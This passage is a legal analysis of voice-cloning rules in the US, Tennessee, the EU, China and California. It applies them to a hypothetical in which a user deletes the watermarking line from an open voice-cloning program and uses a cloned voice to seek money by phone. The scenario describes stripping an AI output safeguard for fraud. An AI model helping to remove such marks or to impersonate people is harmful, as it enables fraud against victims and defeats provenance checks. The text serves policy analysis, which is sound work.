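No federal law gives Americans a general right over digital copies of their voice. The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would create one and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica of someone's voice or likeness (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026) and also amended its text (U.S. Congress, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

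A version introduced in 2025 covered replicas and some tools, but only tools designed mainly to imitate specifically identified people without permission. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, similarly lets people sue anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice, if the distributor knows that the person has not authorised this. A model fine-tuned to sing like one star could fall under that rule, but a general cloning model probably would not, even though it can imitate the same singer from a short clip.

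### One model, one host and one impostor

Suppose a small company publishes a voice-cloning model on 1 December 2026. The download includes weights, a reference encoder and a program with a simple interface. The program adds a watermark after the speech is generated. A platform hosts the files. A user deletes the line of code that adds the watermark, clones a stranger's voice and phones the stranger's employer to ask for money. The table applies each set of rules as if the company, the platform and the user were all in the same place.

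| | Developer | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Has a marking duty; possible breach if the watermark is too easy to remove | No marking duty | Possible breach of the duty to disclose a deepfake |
| China | Probably no breach if it runs no service | No clear breach | Violates the stranger's voice rights; may breach the ban on removing labels |
| California | No breach with fewer than a million monthly users | No breach before 1 January 2027 | No breach of the Transparency Act |
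| US federal law | No duty to mark speech | No duty to mark speech | No digital-replica law yet |

The user has committed or attempted fraud in every case, and a victim may have further claims under privacy or data-protection law. These general laws apply however the user made the voice, but they work only if someone can identify the caller.

Whether the developer in the EU has complied depends on what "robust" means for an open model. The developer can argue that it marked the speech and the user removed the mark. A regulator could reply that researchers have already put watermarks into the weights of vocoders and codecs, so adding the mark in a final step that anyone can delete falls short of the state of the art. The developer could answer that nobody has shown that watermarks in the weights survive deliberate retraining of a speech model.

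If the company had published only the weights, it might have had no marking duty. The duty would then fall on whoever turned the weights into a system. That works when a business builds the system for a product, but an impostor who builds one at home has no interest in complying.

The European host has no marking duty because it neither developed the system nor used it. Conventus Law reports that the draft guidelines also did not count platforms as deployers if they merely spread synthetic content. The EU's Digital Services Act still requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content, and hosts can become liable if they know about such content and don't act.

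The user's own position under the AI Act is uncertain. Article 50 doesn't explicitly forbid users from removing a watermark. The duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't cover purely personal activity, but an attempt to obtain money from a company is hard to describe as purely personal. According to Conventus Law, the exception is narrow under the draft guidelines. For example, it would not protect someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's decisions.

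Removing a label from a finished file is clearly a more serious problem for the user in China than in the EU. In this example, however, the user changed the program so that it never added a label, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as deleting or hiding one. Either way, the user violates the stranger's voice rights.

Unlike the original program, the altered copy does not place a mark in the speech it generates. If the user uploads the copy to the same Californian platform, the broad reading of AB 853 would require the platform, from January, to stop offering it to Californians once the platform knew the mark was missing. Under the narrow reading, the platform could leave the copy online because the company that made the model has too few users.
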